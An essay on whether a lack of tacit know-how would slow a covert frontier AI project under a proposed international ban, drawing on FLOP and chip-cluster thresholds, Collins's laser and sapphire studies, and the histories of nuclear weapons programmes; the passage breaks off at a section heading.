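# Tacit expertise and the barriers facing secret AI development

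## The claim that a secret AI project would lack the know-how it needs

Covert AI development means building advanced AI while hiding the work, or its purpose, from outside authorities or rivals. There is no public record of a covert project working on frontier AI, the most capable models at any given time. Predictions about how such a project would fare must therefore rest largely on analogies with secret weapons programmes and other closed research, and on what known developers disclose about their own work.

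Some argue that a secret AI project would struggle even with plenty of money and machines because it would lack know-how, the practical ability to get results. Some know-how is public, in papers and code. Some is secret, meaning that its holders have put it into words but withhold it, so anyone who obtains the document obtains the knowledge. The rest is tacit, meaning that people use it without having put it into words, and perhaps could not. If the tacit share is large, hiding from other researchers makes a project less capable, and the difficulty of the work gives some help to a government that wants to stop it.

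### What goes into AI progress

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which an automated training process adjusts until the model performs well. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) follows the common practice of attributing progress in such models to compute, data and algorithms. Aaron Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, wants to know whether governments could check that nobody is breaking a ban on AI research.

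Compute is processing power. Developers measure the compute used in a training run in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. They often measure the capacity of a group of chips in H100-equivalents, after a common Nvidia chip that performs up to about 10^15 operations a second. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) quotes a figure of roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP for training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. Data are the text, code and other material from which a model learns, including practice tasks on which its attempts are scored.

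Algorithms include the design of the model, the training procedure, and the method for spreading the work over many chips. A better algorithm yields more capability from the same compute and data. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. Progress also comes in jumps. According to the same line of research, the transformer, the model design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to around two years of ordinary progress.

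People are the hardest input to count. AI development needs people who can think of better algorithms, choose which experiments to run with scarce compute, and work out why a training run has gone wrong. Scher notes that practitioners report many ideas that do well in small experiments but scale poorly. A researcher who can guess early which ideas will scale saves a great deal of compute, and it is at least plausible that much of this judgement has never been written down. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide have it.

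### Who might try

Scher has three kinds of violator in mind, and a shortage of know-how would affect them quite differently.

The most worrying secret project is one run by a state, something like a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. Its managers are very good at security, they may control data centres that inspectors don't know about, and the outside world may not know that the project exists. Such a project can buy or divert chips more easily than it can hire people who have trained frontier models, and if those people live abroad, it has to recruit them from there or do without them. The know-how argument is strongest here, with one large exception. A government that already has a leading developer on its soil could move a team from that company into secret work, and the team would bring its know-how. Scher and colleagues describe the United States and China as the centres of most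 frontier AI development, so the argument applies least to the two governments with the greatest means.

The second kind, an established developer that breaks the rules, already has the know-how. Scher's examples of established developers are OpenAI, DeepSeek and Prime Intellect, which he takes to be generally law-abiding. Under a ban, they could keep serving their existing models, and some of that permitted work would closely resemble the forbidden work. If they broke the ban, they would have to hide the forbidden work from inspectors who know where to find them and from their own employees, any of whom might report it.

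The last group is rogue academics and other researchers with few resources, perhaps driven by ideology. If they make any progress, Scher expects it to come either slowly, through contributions from many individuals, or through a new paradigm (a fundamentally different way of building AI). The slow route would be hard for them because they lack colleagues who have run large projects and the chips they would need to gain experience themselves. They would be at much less of a disadvantage in developing a new paradigm, because nobody has practical experience with a method that does not yet exist. Scher and colleagues also concede that such work might involve only a few researchers and commonly available hardware, whereas they expect a determined intelligence service to notice a large effort.

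### Why the question has come up

All this matters in practice because there are proposals to stop AI research by law. Under the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states to prevent the creation of superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to build it safely, which the drafters think could take decades. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Further training of models that predate the agreement could not exceed 10^23 FLOP. Any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online companion to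 the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same training and chip limits but would put a new international agency in charge.

The limit on clusters reinforces the limit on training. Sixteen H100s at their rated speed perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so a run of 10^24 FLOP would take them two years, or four years at the 50% utilisation that Scher and colleagues assume when they estimate costs. But if the hardware stays fixed while research keeps cutting the necessary compute threefold a year, a model that once took 10^24 FLOP will take 10^22 after a little over four years. The draft lets anyone use that much without asking permission, and the same sixteen chips could complete the run in about a week at their rated speed.

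This is why the draft restricts research as well as chips. It also gives two further reasons. A single innovation on the scale of the transformer could arrive with little warning, and a paradigm other than today's deep learning might need far less compute from the start. The restricted category covers better methods for training general-purpose AI, methods for training across scattered sites outside monitored facilities, and advances in AI chips. States could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish research in the prohibited part of that category. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal if it did not advance general capability.

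Scher and colleagues name two threats to the agreement: countries that stay outside it, and secret state-backed projects in countries that have joined. The Non-Proliferation Treaty generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states down, even though India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without signing it and North Korea did so after leaving it. But Scher and colleagues think an agreement about superintelligence could not survive even one country building it. Leaders who suspected a rival of secret work might also decide it was safer to abandon the agreement and build superintelligence themselves. The agreement's prospects therefore depend a good deal on how fast secret work could progress.

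Controlling chips would not by itself rule out a secret AI project. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) starts from 20.2 million chips produced, of which 15.7 million can be traced to the company that owns them. Much of the remainder is probably traceable too, which leaves about a million chips unaccounted for. The paper judges that hiding a facility of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult but can't be ruled out with full confidence. A comment under *Additional research for Plan A* cites a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a secret project's compute, and a reply points out that this doesn't account for detection. These are rough upper figures, and a real project might get far less. Still, if a covert project could hide chips, the next obstacle might be a lack of skilled people.

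The answer also matters for policy. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published a competing proposal called Plan A, in which the United States and China would agree to a verified slowdown and delay superintelligence to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, told Axios that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights". *AI 2040 transparency plan* compares this policy with three others: publication with redactions, strict security for algorithms, and a ban on compute-intensive AI research, which resembles the institute's proposal. The group currently recommends full transparency. Anyone who thinks missing know-how is the main obstacle to a covert project should find that recommendation alarming, since publication would give the project some of what it lacks. How much it would gain depends on how much of the know-how people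 can write down.

### An earlier form of the dispute

People argued over whether a group could build general AI in secret well before there were FLOP thresholds to evade. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) surveyed ways of dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as systems that perform at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains. Some proposals involved controlling research, including one for review boards like those that oversee medical studies, with powers ranging from supervision and funding limits to complete bans. Such rules need enforcement, and Sotala and Yampolskiy note that the amount of surveillance required depends on how easy it is to develop AGI in secret.

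McGinnis and Miller, both cited in the survey, thought it would be much easier to develop AGI unnoticed than nuclear weapons, because nuclear weapons require substantial infrastructure and AGI, in their view, requires much less. Miller concluded that most nations would violate a treaty against AGI, since each could run a programme in secret. Sotala and Yampolskiy were less sure. They replied briefly that cutting-edge research tends to require major investments, which even fairly modest surveillance might plausibly detect.

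According to the survey, this dispute was about money and infrastructure, not know-how. McGinnis and Miller's view is easier to understand given the state of the field at the time. Sotala and Yampolskiy wrote that supercomputers already rivalled some estimates of the brain's computing capacity, while no software had both the brain's general learning ability and its capacity to scale. If only software was missing, a few clever people anywhere might be able to write it.

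The investment reply has since become stronger for training, because frontier development now takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. It is weaker for research. Scher considers AI research harder to detect than the weapons programmes that intelligence agencies have looked for in the past, because chips and data centres are the only input with much of a physical footprint and research needs relatively few of them. About half of the innovations behind two well-known models took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. The investment reply therefore doesn't rule out a small research effort that spends too little to attract notice, and the know-how argument is an attempt to fill that gap.

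### The argument in five premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Frontier capability needs know-how that is absent from published work.
2. This know-how passes mainly through contact with people who have it.
3. A covert project lacks that contact.
4. Copied models, AI assistants and independent reinvention do not replace it cheaply.
5. Bans, funding cuts and professional norms keep experts away.

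Conclusion: a covert project would be slow, or it would become visible by recruiting.

The conclusion allows that a covert project might eventually succeed. The first four premises are meant to show that it would be slow. To speed up, the project would have to recruit experts, and each one it approached might refuse and report it. Scher would raise that risk with rewards and asylum for whistleblowers, financial intelligence on hiring, and sting operations aimed at researchers willing to join. Under the fifth premise, willing experts would also be scarcer. Scher guesses that a ban would cut total effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10% of its former level, though he calls this estimate speculative.

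How much the conclusion matters depends on how slow a secret project would be. A five-year delay would be decisive in a commercial race, but only a modest gain in a halt meant to last decades, unless it also gave investigators time to find the project.

The argument needs the know-how missing from published work to be largely tacit. Published work might instead leave out a great deal simply because companies keep secrets. The first premise would then be true but the second false, because someone can get a secret from a stolen file without any contact with the people who know it. Evidence that AI companies are secretive therefore doesn't show that the missing know-how is largely tacit.

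The third premise fails for an established developer, and for a state that can compel one to work for it. The fourth is about cost, and what is too expensive depends on the buyer's budget. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, gives a newcomer a finished product without the experience of making it. Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, similarly copies some of the original's abilities. A ministry with a large budget could also afford years of expensive trial and error, while a university group would run out of money.

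The fifth premise can also count against the conclusion. A halt would put many AI researchers out of work, which would make them easier for a secret project to hire. Scher and colleagues recognize this danger and point to the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful jobs and in touch with foreign colleagues. Researchers' attitudes matter too. Sotala and Yampolskiy warned that regulation may be ineffective if developers follow the letter of the law but privately consider it an annoyance and the fears behind it overblown.

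Critics of the argument raise three objections. Some hold that compute is the real barrier. A reply under *Additional research for Plan A* reads, "Algorithms diffuse to covert projects, but compute doesn't", and Kokotajlo argues in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with open projects even if the open projects published their methods. Others hold that know-how leaks quickly, and Scher himself grants that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge and hard to secure. The third objection is that AI systems will soon supply the missing expertise. Scher accepts this logic too, since a hidden project would need only compute once AI could do the research, and he expects the balance between human and machine researchers to shift substantially within the next several years.

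## What tacit knowledge is and how it differs from secrets

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, named tacit knowledge in the mid-twentieth century. He claimed that we know more than we can tell. Kimble's *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge* retells one of Polanyi's examples, in which a carpenter hammers a nail. The carpenter focuses on the nail. His awareness of the hammer guides his hand, but he would struggle to say what his wrist is doing.

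Polanyi thought all knowledge was tacit to some degree. He believed that even a map or a formula means nothing until somebody reads it, and reading draws on skills that the map or formula doesn't contain. If he is right, nobody can separate tacit from explicit knowledge, and it makes little sense to ask what share of an AI company's know-how is tacit. Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University who has studied since the early 1970s how scientists learn from one another, takes a more practical view. In an extract in Kiesling's *New Work on Tacit Knowledge* (2010), he writes that Polanyi made the idea "seem more mysterious than it is". Collins sorts tacit knowledge by what keeps people from putting it into words. His approach is more useful for judging a covert project, because some of these obstacles are much easier to remove than others.

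### Relational, somatic and collective knowledge

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins (2010) calls knowledge relational if people could describe it with some effort but haven't. A family recipe may not mention that the oven runs hot, because everyone who has used the recipe has also used the oven. The cook isn't hiding this, and she would mention it if she saw a guest setting the dial. Similarly, a computer program may work only if someone runs it twice after a restart. Its regular users all know this, and whoever wrote the instructions never thought to include it.

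Somatic knowledge depends on the human body, including the brain. The usual example is balancing on a bicycle, which people can do without being able to explain how. Similarly, many fast typists find a letter more easily by moving their fingers than by picturing the keyboard. Manual skill matters little in building AI, but a trained eye may matter more. An engineer who has looked at thousands of graphs may see that one is wrong before working out why. Machines don't necessarily need this kind of knowledge. Engineers can build one that balances a bicycle by calculation, without a cyclist first explaining the rule.

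Collective knowledge belongs to a social group, and people acquire it by taking part in the group's life. Collins's standard example is the rules of language. He counts cycling as partly collective too, since riding in traffic requires a sense of what other road users expect and will tolerate. Machine-learning researchers' sense of what counts as a convincing result is probably also collective. Nobody specifies how large an improvement has to be, or which rival methods a fair comparison must include. These standards change from year to year, and newcomers learn them when colleagues criticize their experiments.

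### Copying the TEA laser

In the late 1960s, laboratories around the world were trying to make gas lasers more powerful by raising the gas pressure. At high pressure, the electric current that excites the gas tends to collapse into a single arc. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, solved this problem in 1968 by firing very short pulses across the laser's axis. It kept the device secret for two years and announced it in early 1970 as the TEA (transversely excited atmospheric pressure) laser. The laser was not large, and the equipment cost only £500 to £2,000. Anyone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days.

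Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how the technique reached Britain. In the summer of 1971 he identified seven British laboratories, two in government and five in university departments, that had built the laser or were trying to. He found them by asking each one for the names of others. To check the list, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country and searched grant applications and papers citing the original work, but found no others. He interviewed people at all seven and later visited the North American laboratories from which the technique had come.

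Nobody Collins spoke to had got a laser working from written sources alone, though several had tried. Most of the British scientists learned of the laser from a short note in *New Scientist* in January 1970. A more detailed journal article followed in June, and papers citing it then appeared at a rate of about thirteen a quarter. Some preprints and internal reports were also available. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, phone calls or an exchange of staff. Of the twelve transfers of information Collins mapped, four involved someone moving for a longer period. He also heard of two failed attempts to learn from an informant who had all the particulars but had never built the laser himself.

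One visit to a successful laboratory was often not enough. People would go home, fail, and visit or phone again, because their hosts did not know which details mattered. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins describes a large capacitor that had to be connected to the laser's top electrode. Someone working from the circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, but the connecting lead would then be too long for the laser to work. People who had visited another laboratory would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

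Advice could also make the job look harder than it was. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. One British laboratory found the electrodes impossible to make, but another filed them roughly to shape from templates and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both of those lasers worked. Collins estimated that communication between the laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

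Tacit knowledge does not explain all of this, because scientists also withheld information. A member of Origin told Collins that a published article always contains enough to prove that the authors have done something but never enough to let anyone else do it. University laboratories competed for grants and prestige, and some answered a visitor's questions but volunteered nothing. The best evidence for tacit knowledge therefore comes from cases where a willing source still failed to pass on the technique or was wrong about what it required.

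The study also can't show that the written sources would never have been enough, because a laboratory that can phone an expert has little reason to spend years working from papers. Collins accepted that someone might reinvent the laser without reading about it, and noted that one British and one French laboratory had been at most six months behind Origin in building the more advanced version. He also considered his case unusually favourable to his thesis, since the field was new and much of the skill involved visible objects. Anyone who only wanted a laser beam could buy a laser from a manufacturer, as one British laboratory did after failing to build its own. Similarly, a newcomer to AI can download an open-weight model.

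### Trust and the sapphire measurement

Collins's other well-known study, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), describes a measurement that was hard to repeat. The quality factor, or Q, of a material describes how slowly its vibrations die away, so a bell that rings for a long time has a high Q. Physicists designing gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a very high Q to reduce noise, and sapphire looked like the best candidate. For about twenty years, Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had reported values for sapphire of up to 4 × 10^8 at room temperature. Teams at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match them, but none got above about 5 × 10^7 until the summer of 1999.

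To measure Q, the experimenter hangs a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing, and uses a laser to follow the decay. Any energy that leaks into the thread or the clamp above it makes the Q look lower than it is. Western physicists who got low values couldn't tell whether their own technique was poor, the Russians had special crystals, or the Russians were wrong. A Moscow scientist told Collins that certain Western universities had indicated they did not trust the results. The Moscow group added to the doubt by letting people think that its crystals might have come from military work.

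In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. The Glasgow team then spent three weeks on a crystal Checkhov had left behind, trying twenty different suspensions, but reached only about 2 × 10^7. When they wrote to him, he checked the laboratory notebooks and replied that this crystal wasn't as good as he had said. The Glasgow physicists believed him because they had watched him work, though the same reply from a stranger would have sounded like an excuse, and they carried on. He returned in the summer of 1999 with another crystal, and after a week of very long days they measured a Q above 10^8. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

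Some of what the Glasgow team had needed was already in print. The Moscow group's book mentioned that a film of fat between thread and crystal was important, and one of its diagrams showed the crystal hanging from a very short thread. But a reader could easily take the diagram for a rough sketch, and words can't specify exactly the right amount of fat. Checkhov sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear, a method that only some of the Glasgow physicists had suitable skin for. In exploratory runs he accepted a poorer vacuum, which halved the pumping time of two and a half hours. The team said that, most of all, they learned patience from him. They used to accept a low value if it came up several times in a morning, whereas he would go on making tiny adjustments for days.

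Trust mattered because a failed attempt could mean either that the result wasn't real or that the attempt had been done wrong. How long people should keep trying depends on how sure they are that the result is real and how hard they think it is to obtain. One physicist told Collins that nobody who tried to build a helium-neon laser would believe it could work unless they already knew that it did. Researchers on a covert AI project would have the same problem with a method they knew only from a rumour or a stolen report. They wouldn't doubt that frontier models can be built, since those models are public. But after a month of failures they might well give up on a particular training method, because they would have no outside colleague to vouch for it.

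Collins attributes only part of the delay to tacit knowledge. Contact may not have been necessary, since an Australian group briefly reported in July 1999 that it had independently replicated the Russian results using tungsten wire. He also tried to classify the knowledge that had passed between the two laboratories. Much of it had gone unsaid because the two groups were paying attention to different variables, or because pointing worked better than words, or because an expert did something useful without realising that it mattered. He puts abilities such as forming a correct sentence, which people have without knowing how, in a separate category. He saw no sign that any of these had passed from Moscow to Glasgow, since both groups already shared the same broad language of science. The sapphire study therefore provides evidence mostly about relational knowledge and rather little about collective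 knowledge.

### Five explanations for one engineer's judgement

Outsiders who can't reproduce a result may be missing something other than tacit knowledge. Suppose an engineer looks after the training of a large model. She watches the loss, a running measure of the model's errors, which should gradually fall but sometimes jumps. Some jumps pass by themselves, while others are the start of a failure that could waste weeks of computing, and she is unusually good at knowing which ones to ignore.

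A researcher's knowledge is tacit if she can look at a training curve and say to leave the run alone, but can't explain why except that the curve looks like the harmless ones. A junior colleague who sits beside her through several training runs will probably begin to recognize harmless curves too.

If she is instead applying a numerical threshold from an internal document, the knowledge outsiders lack is a secret, of the kind that AI companies bring trade-secret lawsuits over. Collins included concealed tricks of the trade among the things a laboratory visit can reveal, but he set them apart from the rest because the only obstacles to sharing them are unwillingness and lack of space in journals.

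She may simply remember that her team once stopped three runs because of jumps like this one and later found that the runs would have been fine. This is an unrecorded failure. She can describe it in a sentence, but nobody wrote it up. A rival could learn it in a short conversation or by making the same three mistakes, which takes computing time but no special skill.

She may also have a talent for this, and a colleague with the same experience may be much worse at it. In that case, a project that hired her would benefit, but her new colleagues would not become as good by working beside her. Collins notes in an abstract listed in Cardiff University's *Publications* that psychologists and philosophers tend to treat expertise as a property of special individuals. His laser study puts more weight on whom people have worked with.

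Finally, her record may depend a lot on the company's routines. Perhaps the system saves a copy of the model every hour, so a wrong guess loses little work, and the person on night duty always phones her before stopping a run. If she left for a secret project, she could describe these routines, but she would have to get new colleagues to follow them. Her description may also be incomplete. Kimble cites Xerox, whose early attempts to record how its staff worked captured the official version and missed practices that later proved vital.

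A real engineer's judgement probably mixes all of these, and asking her might not reveal the proportions. Collins criticised questionnaire studies of scientists for a similar reason, which is that people forget where they got an idea. They are even less likely to know where they picked up a habit, so statements by AI researchers about how much of their work is tacit deserve some caution.

### The economists' objection

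Cowan, David and Foray (2000) took what they called a sceptical economist's view of tacit knowledge in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*. They set aside knowledge that nobody could put into words as "not very interesting" and concentrated on knowledge that people could write down but don't. Whether people write it down depends on "the perceived costs and benefits" (quoted in Kimble). Four engineers who talk every day have little reason to write a manual, but their employer has more reason to want one if it expects them to leave. The first version is expensive because people may have to invent a vocabulary for it, and in a fast-moving field someone has to keep revising it. A company may also prefer to leave things unwritten because a manual is easier to copy. But new technology has generally made it cheaper to write knowledge down, according to Cowan and Foray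 (1997) in *The Economics of Codification and the Diffusion of Knowledge*.

Cowan and colleagues also suspected that observers mistake written knowledge for tacit knowledge when the manual is out of sight. Researchers may know their reference works so well that they never open them, and a visitor who sees nobody consulting a book may conclude that there isn't one. Cowan and colleagues thought many studies claiming a crucial role for tacit knowledge had made this mistake.

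Collins could grant much of this, since he defines relational knowledge as something people could describe if they made the effort. He even wanted scientists to write more down, and in the sapphire paper he proposed that they report how hard a result was to get, so that readers would know how long to persist. They might report, for instance, that the first success took 17 months and about 165 runs, and that a new sample now takes about seven runs.

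But the TEA laser doesn't fit the economists' account well. One scientist told Collins that he had four contradictory theories of how the more advanced version worked. A complete manual can't have existed out of sight if nobody knew what to put in it, and people can't judge whether a detail is worth recording if they haven't noticed that it matters. Collins would presumably add that any manual needs a reader with the skill to use it, and that a second manual explaining the first would need a skilled reader too. AI development involves both settled techniques, where the economists seem right to me, and techniques that their own inventors don't yet understand, where Collins does.

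The dispute matters because relational knowledge is much easier to lose control of. Once someone writes it down, someone else can steal it. A machine might also learn it from enough records of what engineers saw and did next. AI developers work largely in code and messages that computers store, so their files probably capture more of what they know than a physics paper in 1970 captured of what physicists knew.

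Collective knowledge should be harder to move because it changes as the group changes, so anyone who loses contact falls behind. But the size of this difference is less clear now than it was in 2010. Collins's standard example was language, and language models have since become fluent by training on text, without belonging to a community the way people do.

### The outsider with every document

One way to test a claim that tacit knowledge protects a technology is to ask whether a competent outsider with every document would succeed in reproducing it, and how much longer they would take than people who had done it before. The outsider has the usual training in the field and the same money and machines, but has never worked with anyone who achieved the result. The documents include secret ones, such as source code, internal reports and the logs of failed runs.

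If people receive all the documents and are still delayed, secrecy can't explain the remaining delay. Talent, routines and unrecorded failures could account for some of it, so the delay is only a rough upper limit on what tacit knowledge contributes.

The TEA laser comes fairly close to this test. Outsiders had the published papers and some internal reports, but none of those Collins spoke to had succeeded from these alone by the time he wrote. Someone who had built the simpler version before needed only a few days. An American laboratory was then trying to build the more advanced version from an unusually detailed article, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. This would have been a better test if the laboratory had not started by phoning the authors. In the sapphire case, outsiders had the Moscow group's book and had been trying for some years. The Glasgow team succeeded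 about a year after its first visit to Moscow.

The question about time is likely to matter more for a covert AI project, since a capable group that knows a result is possible can often achieve it eventually. Nobody can run the experiment on a frontier AI company, but some historical cases approximate it, including nuclear weapons programmes that started with another country's designs.

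## What nuclear and biological weapons programmes show about know-how

Several governments have set out to build a nuclear weapon when they already had another country's design. If documents were enough, these governments should have saved most of the time and labour that the first builders spent. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), later a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), the University of Edinburgh sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi examined whether they did. They argued in four steps against the common belief that nobody can uninvent the bomb.

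1. Designing and making a nuclear weapon takes tacit knowledge as well as physics, diagrams and computer programs.
2. People acquire this knowledge by working beside experienced designers and by testing what they build.
3. If design and testing stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations, those who have the knowledge would die without passing it on.
4. Their successors could not recover it from the records and would have to create it again, which need not be easier than it was the first time.

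Nuclear weapons would then be uninvented in a qualified sense. People could still build them, but they would have to reinvent much of the process instead of copying it.

A hidden AI project might start in this position, with plenty of documents but nobody to learn from. The first and last steps of MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument therefore matter most here. They supported these steps with the wartime history of Los Alamos, interviews with weapons designers, and the record of later programmes.

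### What Los Alamos underestimated

The Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico designed the first atomic bombs for the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme. Some physicists expected its job to be easy. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to go there, because he thought the bomb would be obvious once the project had enough plutonium. Robert Oppenheimer, the future director, thought in May 1942 that three experienced men and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000.

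Part of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on the site. Much of the rest came from practical work that the physicists had thought others could do or hadn't foreseen. They had assumed that the armed forces could supply a suitable gun for the simpler type of bomb, but had to design most of it themselves. In 1944 they found that plutonium from reactors behaved differently from the tiny samples they had studied, and had to abandon one of their two main designs. The replacement required fluid physics, where their early work was too formal and mathematical. According to an account that MacKenzie and Spinardi quote, most of the intuitive understanding came from discussions with Geoffrey Taylor, a very experienced British specialist.

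This history is good evidence that brilliant people can misjudge a practical task when they know only the theory, but weaker evidence for tacit knowledge. Nobody had measured the difference between the two kinds of plutonium, but once it was measured, anyone could write it down. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that the physicists might mostly have lacked explicit knowledge from other fields, such as metallurgy and engineering. They think the historical record suggests otherwise, but note that historians had not written it with this question in mind.

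### What the designers said

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current or retired staff of the American weapons laboratories about how designers worked, avoiding classified details. By the late 1980s designers relied heavily on computer simulations, some of them a million lines long, but they insisted that these had not replaced personal judgement. The programs left out important physics, so someone had to decide which approximations to trust. Designers considered a prediction quite good if the measured power of an explosion came within 25 per cent of it.

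Recruits with a background in relevant physics took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. They learned by working with senior designers, who also reviewed their proposals. One designer had tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook and had failed because the subject was "too dynamic". Another interviewee estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s and had never had more than eighty.

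Many of these people had a reason to stress their own judgement. They opposed a ban on nuclear testing, and a ban looks more dangerous if designers need tests to keep their skills. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and neither did the computer specialists, who might have been expected to claim that their programs were sufficient.

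The other, harder problem is that nearly all the interviewees had spent their careers on advanced weapons, which packed as much power as possible into a small device. Slight changes can make such designs fail. Larger, cruder weapons tolerate more variation, and the interviews can't show how much judgement building them requires.

### Programmes that began with somebody else's design

Later programmes are relevant here because their first weapons were fairly basic. The dates below come from MacKenzie and Spinardi, who treat several as approximate.

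| Programme | Work began | First explosion or weapon | Years | Help from an earlier weapons programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None existed |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Detailed stolen design, no personal contact |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No known design or contact with designers |
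| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | Some Soviet data, little help from designers |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | about 10 | Uncertain |
| South Africa | 1971 | 1979 | 8 | Uncertain |

The Soviet bomb project is the closest case to an outsider having every document. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist, worked on the plutonium bomb at Los Alamos as part of the British mission. In June 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a description of the bomb with a detailed diagram. Ted Hall, an American physicist, also spied for Moscow. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a study of what these spies achieved, estimates that the Soviet Union received about 10,000 pages of technical material. Having the design from two sources reassured the Soviet project's leaders, who had reason to fear execution if the first test failed, that it wasn't American disinformation. In August 1945 the United States published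 the Smyth Report, an official history of its own project. The report omitted a good deal, but Soviet engineers could use it as a checklist of problems to solve.

Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, decided to copy the American bomb. Officials wondered why he asked for as many as 70 people, but he eventually needed many times that number. He later said that Fuchs's information had not much reduced the experimental work, because his staff still had to do all the same calculations and experiments. The Soviet bomb still differed from the original in minor ways.

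Khariton's account fits the know-how argument well, though he also had a motive to play down what he owed to a spy. The four years are harder to interpret, because in that time a country devastated by war also built an entire plutonium industry, and nobody knows how long the design work would have taken if the plutonium had been ready at the start. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that spying probably saved the Soviet Union some time, but that it could have built a bomb within a few years anyway. A small saving might mean that documents are of little use without tacit knowledge, or equally that the factories took longer to build than the bomb took to design.

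Unlike the Soviet Union, Britain could draw on more than twenty people who had worked across Los Alamos as members of its wartime mission. Several of them, including Fuchs, later helped write a working manual from memory. The British still took a year longer than the Soviets to build a bomb. They knew what the finished bomb should look like, but often did not know how to make its parts because none of them had done that particular job. An early plan called for fewer than 400 staff in the whole atomic research establishment. By 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them on weapons.

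Britain had more contact with experienced people than the Soviet Union did but finished its atomic bomb later, which suggests that such contact was not the main factor. The British programme had less money and a lower priority than the Soviet one, and other parts of the British government were reluctant to release skilled staff. Britain's twenty well-placed people had also seen only part of what a laboratory of thousands could do. A covert AI project that hired a handful of engineers from a large developer might have similar gaps in its knowledge.

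Livermore, a second American weapons laboratory, offers the best way to separate the difficulty of design from that of producing material. It opened in California in September 1952 with full access to Los Alamos's documents and the national stock of nuclear material, but few of its staff had designed a weapon. Its first two tests, in the spring of 1953, failed so badly that one left its tower standing. A third, in 1954, produced less than a tenth of the expected yield, and Livermore had no success until March 1955.

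Inexperience was probably not the only cause of Livermore's delay of two and a half years, because the laboratory had deliberately avoided copying Los Alamos and was trying out unusual materials. Foreign programmes, which were mostly more cautious, seem to have succeeded at their first test. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that this counts against a strong version of their view. If weapon design depended heavily on skills that only earlier designers had, more first attempts by outsiders would probably have failed.

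American officials said that China had given Pakistan the complete design of a bomb that China had already tested. In *The Less Apparent Component* (2013), an article in a CIA journal, the historian Michael Dennis adds news reports that China also supplied enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. Pakistan apparently still needed several years to master the design, and Dennis thinks China's help did little to speed up the work. If the reports are right, Pakistan is better evidence for tacit knowledge than the Soviet case, because it did not have to wait for material. But the programme was secret, and Dennis makes his claim conditional on the press reports being accurate.

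Iraq's nuclear programme bought equipment instead of receiving a weapon design. It began in the mid-1970s with ample money and computing power, and obtained weapons-related software and advanced machines from Western companies. By the Gulf War of 1991 it had neither enough nuclear material for a bomb nor a settled design. Israel's bombing of Iraq's reactor in 1981 explains part of the delay, but inspectors also found a shortage of skilled people. Iraq still had to develop much of the expertise to use the machines it had bought.

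### The Nth Country Experiment

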